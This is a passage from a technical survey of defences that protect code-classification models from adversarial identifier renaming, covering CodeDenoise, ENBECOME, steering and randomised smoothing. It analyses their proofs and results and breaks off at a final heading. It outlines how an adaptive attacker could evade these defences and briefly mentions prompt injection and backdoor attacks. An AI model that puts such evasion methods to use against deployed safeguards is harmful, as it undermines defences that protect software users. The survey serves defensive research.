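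SPACE can't reproduce some edits, however large a shift it applies, because it can move existing tokens but not add new ones. For example, `CPUArchState` probably splits into more tokens than `inverse`, so a shift can't turn `inverse` into `CPUArchState`. SPACE also can't add an unused variable or reverse a loop.

*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) illustrates how far real names can move a representation. Its attack replaces identifiers to bring a snippet's final vector close to that of a chosen search query, so that a code search engine returns the wrong snippet. Edits from small models also misled larger ones and closed systems, including Gemini-3.1-Pro.

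It is also unclear whether shifting vectors is better than training on text. *SecPO* (2026) compared the two for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after six versions of training with shifted vectors, and 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text examples. Li and colleagues found the opposite for code, where training on rewritten copies barely helped. But their copies were ordinary rewrites, not attacks, and the two studies used very different models and tasks, so neither result settles the question for code.

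### Changing the representation without retraining

A defender can also change a model's internal vectors while it is running, as in the 2026 extension of CodeImprove. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, did this for models that fill in missing type annotations, such as `float`. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until a correct prediction became wrong. They then computed a steering vector for each layer:

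t = average of ( A(x⁺) − A(x⁻) )

A(x⁺) is the layer's vector for the original program, and A(x⁻) is its vector for the edited version. When the edits renamed types, adding t to the vectors at five neighbouring layers of a one-billion-parameter model corrected 90% of the wrong predictions in Python and 75% in TypeScript. The test programs were new to the method.

These figures cover only predictions that were wrong beforehand, so they don't show how many correct predictions steering would make wrong. The edits also weren't chosen to defeat the steering vector. The method may not work on defect detectors either. Lucchetti and Guha think the edits mainly caused the models to lose track of the task, which was to write a type, and a classifier can't fail this way because it can only choose between its classes.

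Steering leaves the weights unchanged, but the defender still needs access to the internal vectors. Steering has also been unreliable in language models more generally. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Steering Vector* that existing methods often do worse than putting an instruction in the prompt and generalise poorly to unfamiliar concepts. Their own method, FLAS, consistently beat prompting on a standard benchmark, but that benchmark doesn't test resistance to adversarial edits in code.

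## Replacing the names behind a likely error with CodeDenoise

CodeDenoise looks for a name that seems to be causing an error, replaces it and classifies the program again. It changes the program's text without changing the model's weights, whereas SPACE, MARVEL and steering all change the vectors inside a model. Tian, Chen and Zhang published CodeDenoise in 2023 as the first input denoising technique for code models. CodeImprove, which also looks for likely errors and rewrites the program, came two years later.

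Tian, Chen and Zhang use "noise" to mean anything in a program that misleads the model without affecting the program's syntax or behaviour. CodeDenoise deals only with noisy names. EP-Shield, by Mu and colleagues, checks whether a name suits the code. CodeDenoise instead tests how changing a name affects the model's answer, so it can replace an ordinary name and ignore a strange one.

The paper's example is a Python bubble sort that a CodeBERT model, trained to recognise 800 programming exercises, misclassifies as a selection sort. When CodeDenoise replaces `a1_selection`, one of the program's six names, with `count`, the model's prediction changes to bubble sort. Replacing any of the other five names did not correct the prediction, nor did replacing `a1_selection` with any of 20 names picked at random from the dataset. CodeDenoise therefore has to find both the right name to replace and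 a good replacement.

### Adding noise to find likely errors

In use, nobody knows which of the model's answers are wrong. CodeDenoise estimates this by making the program noisier:

1. It makes N copies of the program and renames between one and θ randomly chosen identifiers in each. The new names come from the model's vocabulary and must not already occur in the program.
2. The model classifies every copy.
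3. If the majority answer for the copies differs from the answer for the original, CodeDenoise treats the original answer as a likely error. Otherwise it outputs the original answer and stops.

By default, θ is 1 and N is the number of identifiers in the program. CodeDenoise would therefore make six copies of the sorting program, each with one new name. If the model classified four copies as "bubble sort" and two as "selection sort", CodeDenoise would then look for the noisy name.

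The method comes from randomised smoothing for images, and it assumes that small random changes alter a wrong answer more often than a correct one. This assumption is reasonable for a program near the boundary between two classes, where many different changes can alter the answer, but it works less well for an error that depends on a single name.

Suppose that `a1_selection` is the only name in the sorting program that affects the answer. Each copy replaces one of the six names at random. For most copies to give a different answer, at least four of the six copies would have to replace `a1_selection`, which has a probability below 1%. CodeDenoise would almost certainly accept the wrong answer without trying to correct it. The real program's answer may have been easier to change, since replacing the other names could have changed it to a third exercise. But Tian, Chen and Zhang use the example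 only to illustrate the later steps, and it isn't clear that this first check would have flagged it.

### Ranking names by attention

Once CodeDenoise suspects an error, it ranks the program's names by how much they seem to contribute to the answer. It uses attention, the mechanism by which each layer of a model such as CodeBERT decides how much weight to give each piece of the input. For piece i, the average over the n attention layers is

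Wᵢ = ( wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₙ ) / n

where wᵢⱼ is the attention weight of the piece at layer j. CodeDenoise ignores keywords and operators. If a name covers several pieces, because it occurs more than once or the tokeniser splits it, the name gets the highest of their averages. For example, `a1_selection` occurs three times in the sorting program. If the averages at those places were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.06, its score would be 0.09.

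The model has already computed the attention weights, so ranking the names takes almost no extra computation. CodeImprove hides each name and measures the effect, which takes an extra run of the model per name. But a high attention weight doesn't show which class a name supports. A variable called `swapped`, which would be good evidence for a bubble sort, might rank above `a1_selection`.

CodeDenoise uses the ranking only to decide the order in which it tries the names, and it can try all of them if necessary. The order still affects the result because CodeDenoise stops at the first replacement that changes the answer.

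### Choosing and testing a replacement

The new names come from a second model. Tian, Chen and Zhang start with CodeBERT, which can already fill in a hidden name from its context. To make it suggest names typical of programs the classifier handles well, they fine-tune it on the classifier's training programs, leaving out those that the classifier gets wrong. The defender must train a separate name model in advance for each classifier.

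The search works as follows:

1. Hide the highest-ranked name and have the name model suggest a replacement. If the suggestion already occurs in the program, skip to the next name.
2. Put the new name in every place where the old one stood, and classify the result.
3. If the answer has changed, stop and output the new answer.
4. If the answer is the same but the model's confidence in it has fallen, keep the new name. Otherwise restore the old one.
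5. Repeat with the next name. If no names are left, output the original answer.

Suppose the model is 80% confident in "selection sort". If replacing the first name lowers this to 70%, CodeDenoise keeps the replacement. If replacing the second name then raises it to 75%, CodeDenoise restores the old name. If replacing the third name changes the model's answer, the program then has two new names. For a program with six names, CodeDenoise runs the model at most thirteen times: once for the original, six times for the noisy copies and six times for the replacements.

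Tian, Chen and Zhang describe every identifier in the snippet as a candidate for renaming. If this includes functions defined elsewhere, some of the renamed copies would no longer run. This does little harm if the rewritten program only goes to the classifier, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to keep the cleaned-up version.

### Results for eighteen models

The tests covered CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each fine-tuned on six datasets. The table shows the share of each model's errors that CodeDenoise corrected on the full test sets.

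| Task | Classes | Test inputs | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution, Python | 66 | 132 | 30.43% | 23.33% | 40.91% |
| Defect prediction, C and C++ | 4 | 6,764 | 20.45% | 28.37% | 14.52% |
| Recognising exercises, C | 104 | 10,395 | 19.91% | 16.67% | 15.75% |
| Recognising exercises, C++ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20.19% | 5.12% | 14.41% |
| Recognising exercises, Python | 800 | 48,000 | 27.34% | 17.79% | 18.48% |
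| Recognising exercises, Java | 250 | 15,000 | 29.01% | 25.68% | 25.93% |

The average is 21.91%. On average, CodeDenoise also made 0.09% of the correct answers wrong and changed 1.58 names per program. Accuracy rose for all eighteen models, and these are good results for a method that doesn't change the classifier.

CodeDenoise raised accuracy by an average of 2.04 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain came from the three authorship attribution models. It corrected only seven to nine files for each of them. The other fifteen models gained about 1.35 points on average, based on the published rates. Several of these were already more than 97% accurate and had little room to improve.

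Tian, Chen and Zhang also compared CodeDenoise with further fine-tuning. They split each test set in half, fine-tuned the models on one half and tested both methods on the other. Fine-tuning corrected 9.55% of the errors and CodeDenoise corrected 22.39%. Fine-tuning was a fairly weak baseline here, because half a test set increased the training data by only an eighth to a sixth. A defender can also apply CodeDenoise to a fine-tuned model.

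CodeDenoise took an average of 0.48 seconds per input. That equals the 36 hours for the whole test divided by its roughly 270,000 inputs, so the average includes programs that passed the first check and needed no repair. Repairing a flagged program therefore takes longer. CodeImprove's 50 to 59 seconds cover only the programs it adapts, so comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the difference. The 36 hours also can't include training the eighteen name models, whereas the 133 hours reported for fine-tuning cover a process that is mostly training.

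### One defect model in numbers

The comparison used half of the defect prediction test set, or 3,382 programs. CodeBERT classified 2,897 of them correctly (85.66%) and 485 incorrectly. CodeDenoise corrected 22.47% of the errors and turned 0.24% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The table shows these rates as numbers of programs and adds two versions of CodeDenoise with a different first check.

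| Method | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 85.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 29 | 17 | 86.01% |
| CodeDenoise | 109 | 7 | 88.68% |
| CodeDenoise with no first check | about 197 | about 386 | about 80% |
| CodeDenoise with a perfect first check | about 197 | 0 | about 91.5% |

The last two rows are estimates that assume CodeBERT matches the average of the three defect models, because Tian, Chen and Zhang report only averages. With no first check, CodeDenoise tries to repair every program, and it made 13.32% of the correct answers wrong. To simulate a perfect check, the researchers ran the repair steps only on the programs that the model had misclassified, which corrected 40.67% of them.

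The first check is essential because the model's correct answers outnumber its errors by six to one. A repair method that corrects 40% of the errors still does more harm than good if it breaks more than about 7% of the correct answers. The search for new names is bound to break some, because CodeDenoise removes names that supported the model's answer and looks for any replacement that changes it.

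The check also misses many errors that the later steps could have corrected. On the full test sets, CodeDenoise corrected an average of 21.12% of the three defect models' errors, about half the 40.67% it could have corrected with a perfect check. Even with a perfect check, it could not correct the remaining 59%. Some of these programs may be hard for reasons unrelated to names, but a better name model or a more thorough search might correct others.

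For CodeBERT alone, CodeDenoise corrected 20.45% of errors and broke 0.35% of correct answers on the full test set, slightly worse than on the half. On the same set of contest programs, CodeDenoise's gain is similar to CodeImprove's for CodeBERT and larger for GraphCodeBERT, although the two papers used different fine-tuned copies of the models.

### Replacing one step at a time

To find out how much each step contributes, Tian, Chen and Zhang replaced them individually. The results are averages over all eighteen models.

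| Version | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeDenoise | 21.91% | 0.09% | 1.58 |
| Uncertainty score instead of noisy copies | 16.91% | 0.52% | 2.25 |
| Names tried in random order | 14.65% | 0.41% | 3.79 |
| Replacement names from ordinary CodeBERT | 15.50% | 0.34% | 2.27 |
| Random replacement names | 10.84% | 0.52% | 3.27 |

DeepGini, the uncertainty score, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If a model assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another, the score is 0.18. If it divides its probability equally among four classes, the score is 0.75. CodeDenoise did better than DeepGini for nearly every model, but DeepGini may have been at a disadvantage because its threshold came from the training data. Models are usually more confident on programs they have trained on, so a threshold that suits those programs may not suit new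 ones.

Confidence scores are fairly informative for this kind of defect prediction. When Rathnasuriya and Yang had seven models withhold doubtful answers on the same contest programs, average accuracy with the better scores was 0.915 to 0.928, compared with 0.76 to 0.85 when the models withheld nothing. DeepGini with a threshold chosen on separate validation data might have come closer to CodeDenoise.

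The comparison with ordinary CodeBERT also doesn't separate two possible sources of the gain. CodeDenoise's name model had extra training on programs from the task, and that training left out misclassified programs. Many classifiers get nearly all of their training programs right, so leaving out the misclassified ones may remove very little, and the gain could come mainly from the extra training.

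Tian, Chen and Zhang also varied the settings of the first check. Allowing up to five renamed identifiers per copy raised the share of errors corrected to 26.08%, but it also raised the share of correct answers broken from 0.09% to 0.29% and the time to 1.70 seconds. Making five times as many copies, with one renamed identifier each, corrected almost as many errors (25.99%), broke only 0.08% of the correct answers and took 1.63 seconds. For a defender who can accept a longer running time, making more copies is therefore a better first step than renaming more identifiers in each.

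### Taking the majority answer instead

Tian, Chen and Zhang also tested a method that skips the search for new names. Whenever the first check flagged a program, they used the majority answer from its noisy copies as the final one. For the three defect models, this corrected only 1.47% of the errors, compared with 20.92% for CodeDenoise.

That figure is suspiciously low. CodeDenoise can correct an error only if the first check flags it, so the check must have flagged at least 20.92% of the errors. The majority answer was therefore right for at most 7% of the flagged errors. Defect prediction has four classes, so choosing at random among the three the model had not predicted would have been right about a third of the time.

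The figure for broken answers doesn't fit either. When the check flags a correct answer, the majority answer is different and therefore wrong, so voting breaks every correct answer that the check flags. Voting broke 0.33% of the correct answers, so the check must have flagged only 0.33% of them. Yet the three versions with random ordering or other replacement names, which use the same check and can only break answers it flags, broke an average of 0.45% to 0.52% on these defect models. The voting test probably used different settings or contains a mistake, so it is poor evidence against voting. Han and colleagues do use the majority answer as the final one in ENBECOME, and they can also guarantee that it won't change if a limited number of identifiers are renamed.

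With only two classes, the later steps add little. If the model labels a function "sound" but most of the noisy copies are labelled "vulnerable", the search for new names can only end in "vulnerable" or fall back on "sound", so at best it checks the vote. All six datasets had at least four classes, so CodeDenoise remains untested on two-class vulnerability detection, the task most of the other defences were designed for.

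### The test on ALERT's edits

The results so far concern errors on ordinary code. Tian, Chen and Zhang also ran a small test on adversarial examples that ALERT had generated for the three defect models. CodeDenoise flagged 90.59% of them and, in the paper's words, "successfully denoises 56.17% of them". It therefore restored the correct answer for about 56% of the adversarial examples if the quoted "them" means all of them, or about 51% if it means only the flagged ones.

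Both figures are more than twice the 21% that CodeDenoise achieved on the same models' ordinary errors, probably because ALERT stops as soon as an edit changes the model's answer. Its examples therefore tend to lie just across the model's decision boundary, where a random rename can easily push them back. Yang and colleagues also found that ALERT changes fewer variables than the older MHM attack, which leaves fewer names to repair.

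As with CodeImprove, an alarm is weak evidence of an attack, since the check also flags ordinary errors. This hardly matters to a defender who only wants the right answer, because CodeDenoise tries to repair ordinary errors and those caused by attacks in the same way.

ALERT had made these examples for the undefended models, and nobody ran it against a model with CodeDenoise in place.

### Errors that survive a single rename

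An adaptive attacker can look for edits that the first check won't flag. Suppose a model scores "defective" 1 point above "sound" for a function, and the attacker finds two renames that each lower this lead by 2. One rename is enough to change the answer, since it turns the lead into −1, but making both turns it into −3. Removing either new name then brings the lead back only to −1, so the answer stays wrong in every copy that changes a single name. The first check finds nothing unusual, so the search that might have replaced both names never begins.

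This takes the attacker some extra work, because they have to keep searching after the first success and test each candidate on a set of renamed copies, as CodeDenoise does. They need only the model's answers for this, not its weights. A defender could respond by renaming more identifiers per copy, but that would break more of the model's answers.

Ordinary errors can be stable in the same way. If a model has learned to associate a style of naming with sound code, every name in the function supports the same wrong answer, and changing one at a time does not change the prediction.

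CodeDenoise also can't handle noise in a program's structure, as Tian, Chen and Zhang acknowledge. It can rename an unused variable that an attacker has added, which may be enough if the variable's name caused the error. But if the attacker has reversed a condition or rewritten a loop, there is no noisy name to find. Renaming an identifier might still happen to restore the correct answer, but the altered structure would remain.

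CodeDenoise also can't check whether a changed answer is right, and it accepts the first one that differs from the original. With 1,000 possible exercises, this can easily replace one wrong answer with another. The paper's results don't include such cases, because they neither correct an error nor break a correct answer. They may partly explain why CodeDenoise corrected only 5.12% of GraphCodeBERT's errors on the C++ exercises, but the number of classes isn't the whole explanation, because CodeDenoise corrected 20.19% of CodeBERT's errors on the same dataset.

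The ranking step needs the model's attention weights, which a team that rents its model through an interface usually can't see. The other steps need only the model's answers and confidence scores, plus the programs used to train the classifier, which the name model requires. The team could try the names in random order and accept the lower correction rate found in the ablation test, or it could measure the effect of hiding each name, which takes more queries. Rathnasuriya and Yang also leave models available only through an interface to future work on their own system.

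### Work since 2023

*Advancing Language Models for Code-related Tasks*, Tian's January 2026 summary of his research, repeats the original averages for CodeDenoise and adds no new results. The problem CodeDenoise addresses remains, however. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tested how well language models summarise code and match it with its documentation after the names lose their meaning. After removing the information in local names, the experiment also moved the names of outside functions and variables away from where the code uses them, and every model did worse still. This change also added an extra block of code, which may explain part of the drop.

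Newer denoising methods often use a language model to clean the code. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) compares three such methods on models with 1.3 to 32 billion parameters. One puts a few examples in the prompt, another uses a larger model, and a third has the model clean its own input repeatedly until nothing changes. The third was the most robust of these, but the paper's own method, NTRL-Code, did better. NTRL-Code uses reinforcement learning on unlabelled noisy samples, so it lacks CodeDenoise's advantage of leaving the model's weights unchanged.

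CodeDenoise has also become a baseline for defences against renaming. The software release *UNICODE* (2025) compares UniCode, which replaces every name in a program, with six methods including CodeDenoise, and reports that UniCode gave the best protection in 82.22% of the test cases. Two of CodeDenoise's three creators have since taken a similar approach in *CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which converts every program to a standard form before the model classifies it, so it no longer has to guess which answers are wrong.

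## Voting over randomly renamed copies with ENBECOME

CodeDenoise classifies noisy copies of a program only to decide whether to suspect the model's answer. ENBECOME, which Han and colleagues published in March 2026, instead outputs the majority answer across the copies. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights or confidence scores. For each program, it also computes a certified radius, the number of identifiers an attacker could change without changing the majority answer. As far as Han and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for code models. The vote works well against existing adversarial examples, but the guarantee has a gap because its proof assumes the copies hide the altered names completely, while ENBECOME only misspells them.

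### Randomised smoothing for images

Randomised smoothing means classifying many randomly altered copies of an input and taking the majority answer. The best-known guarantee for it comes from image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and defined the smoothed answer as the class that the model f gives most often:

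g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε is the noise

Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for any change to the image that is shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies split 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. On this scale, a change of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or shift 100 pixels by a tenth of the brightness range.

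The guarantee works because changing an image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from the move. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and its share of copies with the original answer falls from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With two classes, this probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which matches the formula for R when p_B is 1 − p_A. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the result holds for networks of any size or design.

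Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of the test images. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

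This method does not carry over directly to code because a defender cannot add a little Gaussian noise to a variable name. The defender could add noise to the vectors inside the model, but the radius would then be a distance between vectors, and a single rename can move a vector further than that radius. A useful guarantee for code has to hold for up to a given number of changed identifiers, whatever their new names are.

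### Counting changed pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a guarantee that counts changes. It covers attackers who can alter only a few pixels but can alter those as much as they like. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a special value that means "no information". A copy that keeps none of the attacker's pixels is identical to a copy of the original image, so the attack has no effect on it. If the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them, the share of copies that keep at least one changed pixel is

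Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A class's share of the vote can therefore rise or fall by at most Δ.

Levine and Feizi tested images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each and kept 45 pixels per copy. An attacker who changes 8 pixels then affects about 38% of the copies, so the answer is safe if the model gave it for more than 88% of them. Half of the test images had a certified radius of at least 8 pixels. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to systems that rank texts, by masking random words.

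### How ENBECOME votes

ENBECOME does the following with each program:

1. It chooses 90% of the identifiers at random.
2. It edits the characters of each chosen identifier by inserting, replacing or deleting some of them. Every occurrence of a name gets the same edit, and longer names get more edits.
3. It repeats this to make N copies, 100 by default, and has the model classify each one.
4. It outputs the majority answer.
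5. It computes the certified radius from the vote counts.

In Han and colleagues' example, a parameter `env` becomes `enQv` after an insertion, `enQ` after a replacement and `nv` after a deletion. Random edits could occasionally produce an invalid name, such as by deleting the only letter of `s`, but this does little harm because only the classifier receives the copies.

The perturbation rate controls what share of a name's characters the edits affect. Even at a high rate, about a tenth of the program's identifiers stay unchanged in each copy.

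### The main steps of the proof

The proof closely follows the one by Levine and Feizi, with identifiers in place of pixels. Suppose a program has h identifiers, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes r. Let p(x) be the probability that a random copy of the original program x gets the answer y, and p(x′) the same probability for the attacked program x′.

First, split the copies into those that keep at least one of the changed identifiers and those that keep none. If a copy keeps none, the original and the attacked program produce the same copy, so these copies contribute equally to p(x) and p(x′). Any difference must come from the other copies, whose share is

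β = 1 − C(h−r, k) / C(h, k)

In the worst case, every copy in this group that gave the answer y now gives a different one. Han and colleagues bound the resulting loss by

p(x) − p(x′) ≤ β · p̄

where p̄ is an upper bound on p(x). With p̲ as a lower bound on p(x), the majority answer cannot change if

p̲ − β · p̄ > 0.5

The certified radius is the largest r that satisfies this condition.

The paper describes k in one place as the number of identifiers that ENBECOME edits and in another as the number it keeps. Only the second reading can produce the reported radii. If k were 90% of the identifiers, β would be about 0.9 for a single change, and no program could have a radius of 1.

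### From vote counts to a radius

For a function with ten identifiers, each copy keeps one of them, so β is r/10. The bounds come from the Beta distribution, which gives the range of true probabilities compatible with a given number of votes. Han and colleagues set the error rate α for each bound to 0.001.

| Votes for the winning answer, out of 100 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified radius |
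|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 4 |
| 90 | 0.775 | 0.964 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.654 | 0.898 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.544 | 0.821 | 0 |

With 90 votes, two changed identifiers give 0.775 − 0.2 × 0.964, or about 0.58, which is above one half. Three give about 0.49, which is below one half, so the radius is 2. With 70 votes, the answer wins easily, but changing one identifier might reverse it.

Even a unanimous vote certifies the answer against changes to at most four of the ten identifiers. More copies would not raise this limit, because five changed identifiers affect half of the copies, and the answer needs more than half. Raising it requires keeping fewer names. If the copies kept no names, β would be 0 and the radius unlimited, since renaming cannot affect a model that never receives the names.

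### The attacker's names survive misspelling

The proof depends on the claim that the original and the attacked program produce the same copy when the copy keeps none of the changed identifiers. This is true if the defence erases the names it doesn't keep, as Levine and Feizi erase pixels. ENBECOME edits them instead. It might turn `inverse` into `invQrse`, and the attacker's `CPUArchState` into `CPUArhState`. The two copies then differ, and the model still receives most of the attacker's name.

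The proof requires the random edits to produce any given name equally often from both starting names. Han and colleagues point out that insertions, replacements and deletions can turn any name into any other. That is true, but it doesn't meet the requirement, since a few edits to `inverse` will hardly ever produce `CPUArhState`.

As a counterexample, suppose a model classifies a function as sound if any of its names has ten or more letters, and as defective otherwise. A function has ten identifiers, none longer than seven letters, and ENBECOME edits about 30% of the characters in a name. The edited names never reach ten letters, so all 100 copies are classified as defective, and the certified radius is 4. The attacker then renames `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, which has twelve letters. A few edits rarely bring it below ten, so nearly all the copies are now classified as sound, even though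 the original answer was supposed to be safe against up to four renames.

No real model follows such a crude rule, but the theorem is stated for every model. As written, it applies instead to a defence that replaces the chosen names with placeholders. For that defence, it would cover any consistent renaming of up to r identifiers, whatever the new names are, as long as nothing else in the program changed.

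A valid proof for character edits may be possible, but the radii would probably be smaller. Levine and Feizi's method erases pixels. They compared it with a guarantee that other researchers developed at about the same time, based on changing pixels with random noise. Erasing gave a median radius of 8 pixels instead of 4 on handwritten digits, and 16 instead of 1 on ImageNet.

Character edits leave the names partly readable, which may help a model that has never trained on programs without names. Levine and Feizi trained their classifier on images with erased pixels. Code2vec, which had no similar training, became much less accurate when every variable name was hidden.

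### Further conditions on the guarantee

The proof's bound β · p̄ also relies on an independence assumption that may not hold, namely that copies containing a changed identifier are no more likely than others to have had the right answer. But an attacker will choose the identifiers that support the right answer. Suppose again that each copy keeps one of ten names and erases the rest, and that the model is right for nine of the ten, so p(x) is 0.9. By the formula, at least 54% of the copies should keep the right answer after four changes. If the attacker changes four of the nine names that give the right answer, only 50% do.

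Levine and Feizi avoid this error by subtracting the whole of Δ. Doing the same in ENBECOME would leave every radius in the table unchanged. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) describes a later, tighter analysis of the erasing method, which might recover a little of the radius lost to the correction in other cases.

Sampling adds uncertainty. Each of the two bounds fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, so both hold with at least 99.8% confidence. They guarantee the majority over all possible copies, not the result of a single vote. With a unanimous vote and four changed identifiers, the condition above ensures only that at least 53% of all possible copies keep the answer. If the share were 53%, a new vote over 100 copies would be wrong about one time in four.

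ENBECOME always returns an answer, whereas Cohen and colleagues let the smoothed classifier abstain when the vote is too close. However, an attacker who cannot reverse the vote may still make it close enough that the classifier abstains, and someone then has to review the program.

It is also unclear what a radius of r guarantees. The definition and the theorem cover up to r changed identifiers, but the description of the algorithm gives the limit as "fewer than r". A function with a radius of 1 is therefore protected against one rename under the first reading and against none under the second.

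### Results against existing attacks

The main tests used CodeBERT on defect detection and clone detection. They compared ENBECOME with RoPGen and SPACE, which both retrain the model. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| Defect detection | ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
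| Defect detection | CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection | CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

ENBECOME reduced the average from 42.43% to 9.74% in defect detection, less than half of RoPGen's 21.77%, and from 21.51% to 1.33% in clone detection. The paper gives RoPGen's average for clone detection as 3.52%, but the three rates above average 5.54%, so ENBECOME's lead is larger than Han and colleagues claim.

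The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy for defect detection, but the results table shows a rise of the same size, from 61.86% to 62.15%. In a separate test on 1,000 functions, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%. Randomly renaming nine in ten names therefore made little difference, which suggests that CodeBERT gains little from names on this dataset. Names matter more on the CodeChef contest programs, where accuracy fell by 4.26 percentage points while the attack success rate fell from 81.53% to 17.12%.

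Han and colleagues also tested ALERT in defect detection on other models:

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | ALERT's success, before and after | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% → 63.10% | 79.11% → 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.86% → 62.15% | 46.80% → 8.74% | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20% → 63.61% | 77.88% → 13.32% | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14% → 49.01% | 86.54% → 30.04% | 1.74 |
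| CodeLlama | 48.16% → 45.75% | 68.74% → 28.65% | 1.02 |

The vote helped every model, although ALERT still succeeded at least a quarter of the time against three of them. ENBECOME also reduced the success rate of BadCode, a backdoor attack, from over 96% to 9.30% in clone detection, but only from 91.55% to 42.31% in defect detection.

CODA's edits include renaming, so the good results against it don't show that voting stops structural edits. The copies all have the same structure as the attacked program, so if a reversed condition or an inserted loop is enough to mislead the model, it can mislead it in every copy.

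### The missing attack on the vote

These success rates are the share of ready-made adversarial examples that the defended model still misclassifies. Han and colleagues don't describe running any of the attacks against the vote itself, which is the biggest weakness of the experiments. The test of CodeDenoise suggested that examples from ALERT, the attack by Yang and colleagues, are easy to undo because ALERT stops searching at its first success. Han and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, because the model classified most of the 100 renamed copies of a typical adversarial example correctly.

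The strength of the misspelling hardly mattered. Editing about 30% of the characters cut ALERT's success rate from 47.0% to 10.2%, and raising that to 100% lowered it only slightly further, to 9.1%. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 made no real difference. Existing adversarial examples are so fragile that mild misspelling stops most of them, but an attacker who expected this defense could look for names that still mislead the model after being misspelled.

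Such an attack would be practical. The attacker could use the share of votes for the right answer in place of the model's confidence, or estimate that share by sending the same program several times. In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, ALERT needed an average of 1,080 queries per function to attack CodeBERT's defect detection. Running that many queries through ENBECOME would take about 37 minutes, at roughly two seconds per function.

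The two seconds are higher than the 0.724 seconds that Han and colleagues report for inference because they include the time to make the copies. Han and colleagues count that time as preparation, like the training time of RoPGen and SPACE. But retraining happens only once, while ENBECOME must make new copies for every new program. Making them took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions, or about 1.3 seconds each. For clone detection, including this time raises the total from 1.5 to 2.9 seconds per input.

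ENBECOME is still the easier defence to set up. It could process almost 70,000 functions in the 39 hours RoPGen needs to prepare for defect detection. A small team may never classify that many, but a service that scans whole repositories could do so quickly and would save time in the long run by retraining with RoPGen instead.

### A radius of 1.63 identifiers

The average certified radius was 1.63 in defect detection, where functions averaged 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 in clone detection, where they averaged 8.20. The model comparison lists 1.85 for CodeBERT on defect detection, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 1.63.

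Attacks usually change more names than this. The RNNS paper counts the variables renamed in successful attacks on CodeBERT:

| Task | Certified radius | MHM | RNNS | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 1.63 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 3.49 |
| Clone detection | 2.39 | 6.72 | 3.55 | 6.86 |

The two papers used different copies of CodeBERT, and the number of renames varied widely between programs, so some successful attacks fall within the radius. But the typical attack falls outside it, even ignoring the gap in the proof. Most of the protection in the tests therefore came from the fragility of the adversarial examples rather than from the certified guarantee.

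The renamed `av_fft_init`, for example, has three variables, or four identifiers if its own name counts. Either way, a unanimous vote would certify robustness to only one change, but the attacker made two.

Attackers also have no strong reason to stop at two renamed identifiers, because renaming every local variable in a function leaves its behaviour unchanged, and a reviewer who has never read the original may not notice. The guarantee does not cover adding an unused variable, because the proof compares two programs that differ only in the names of their existing identifiers.

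### Whether a certificate amounts to security

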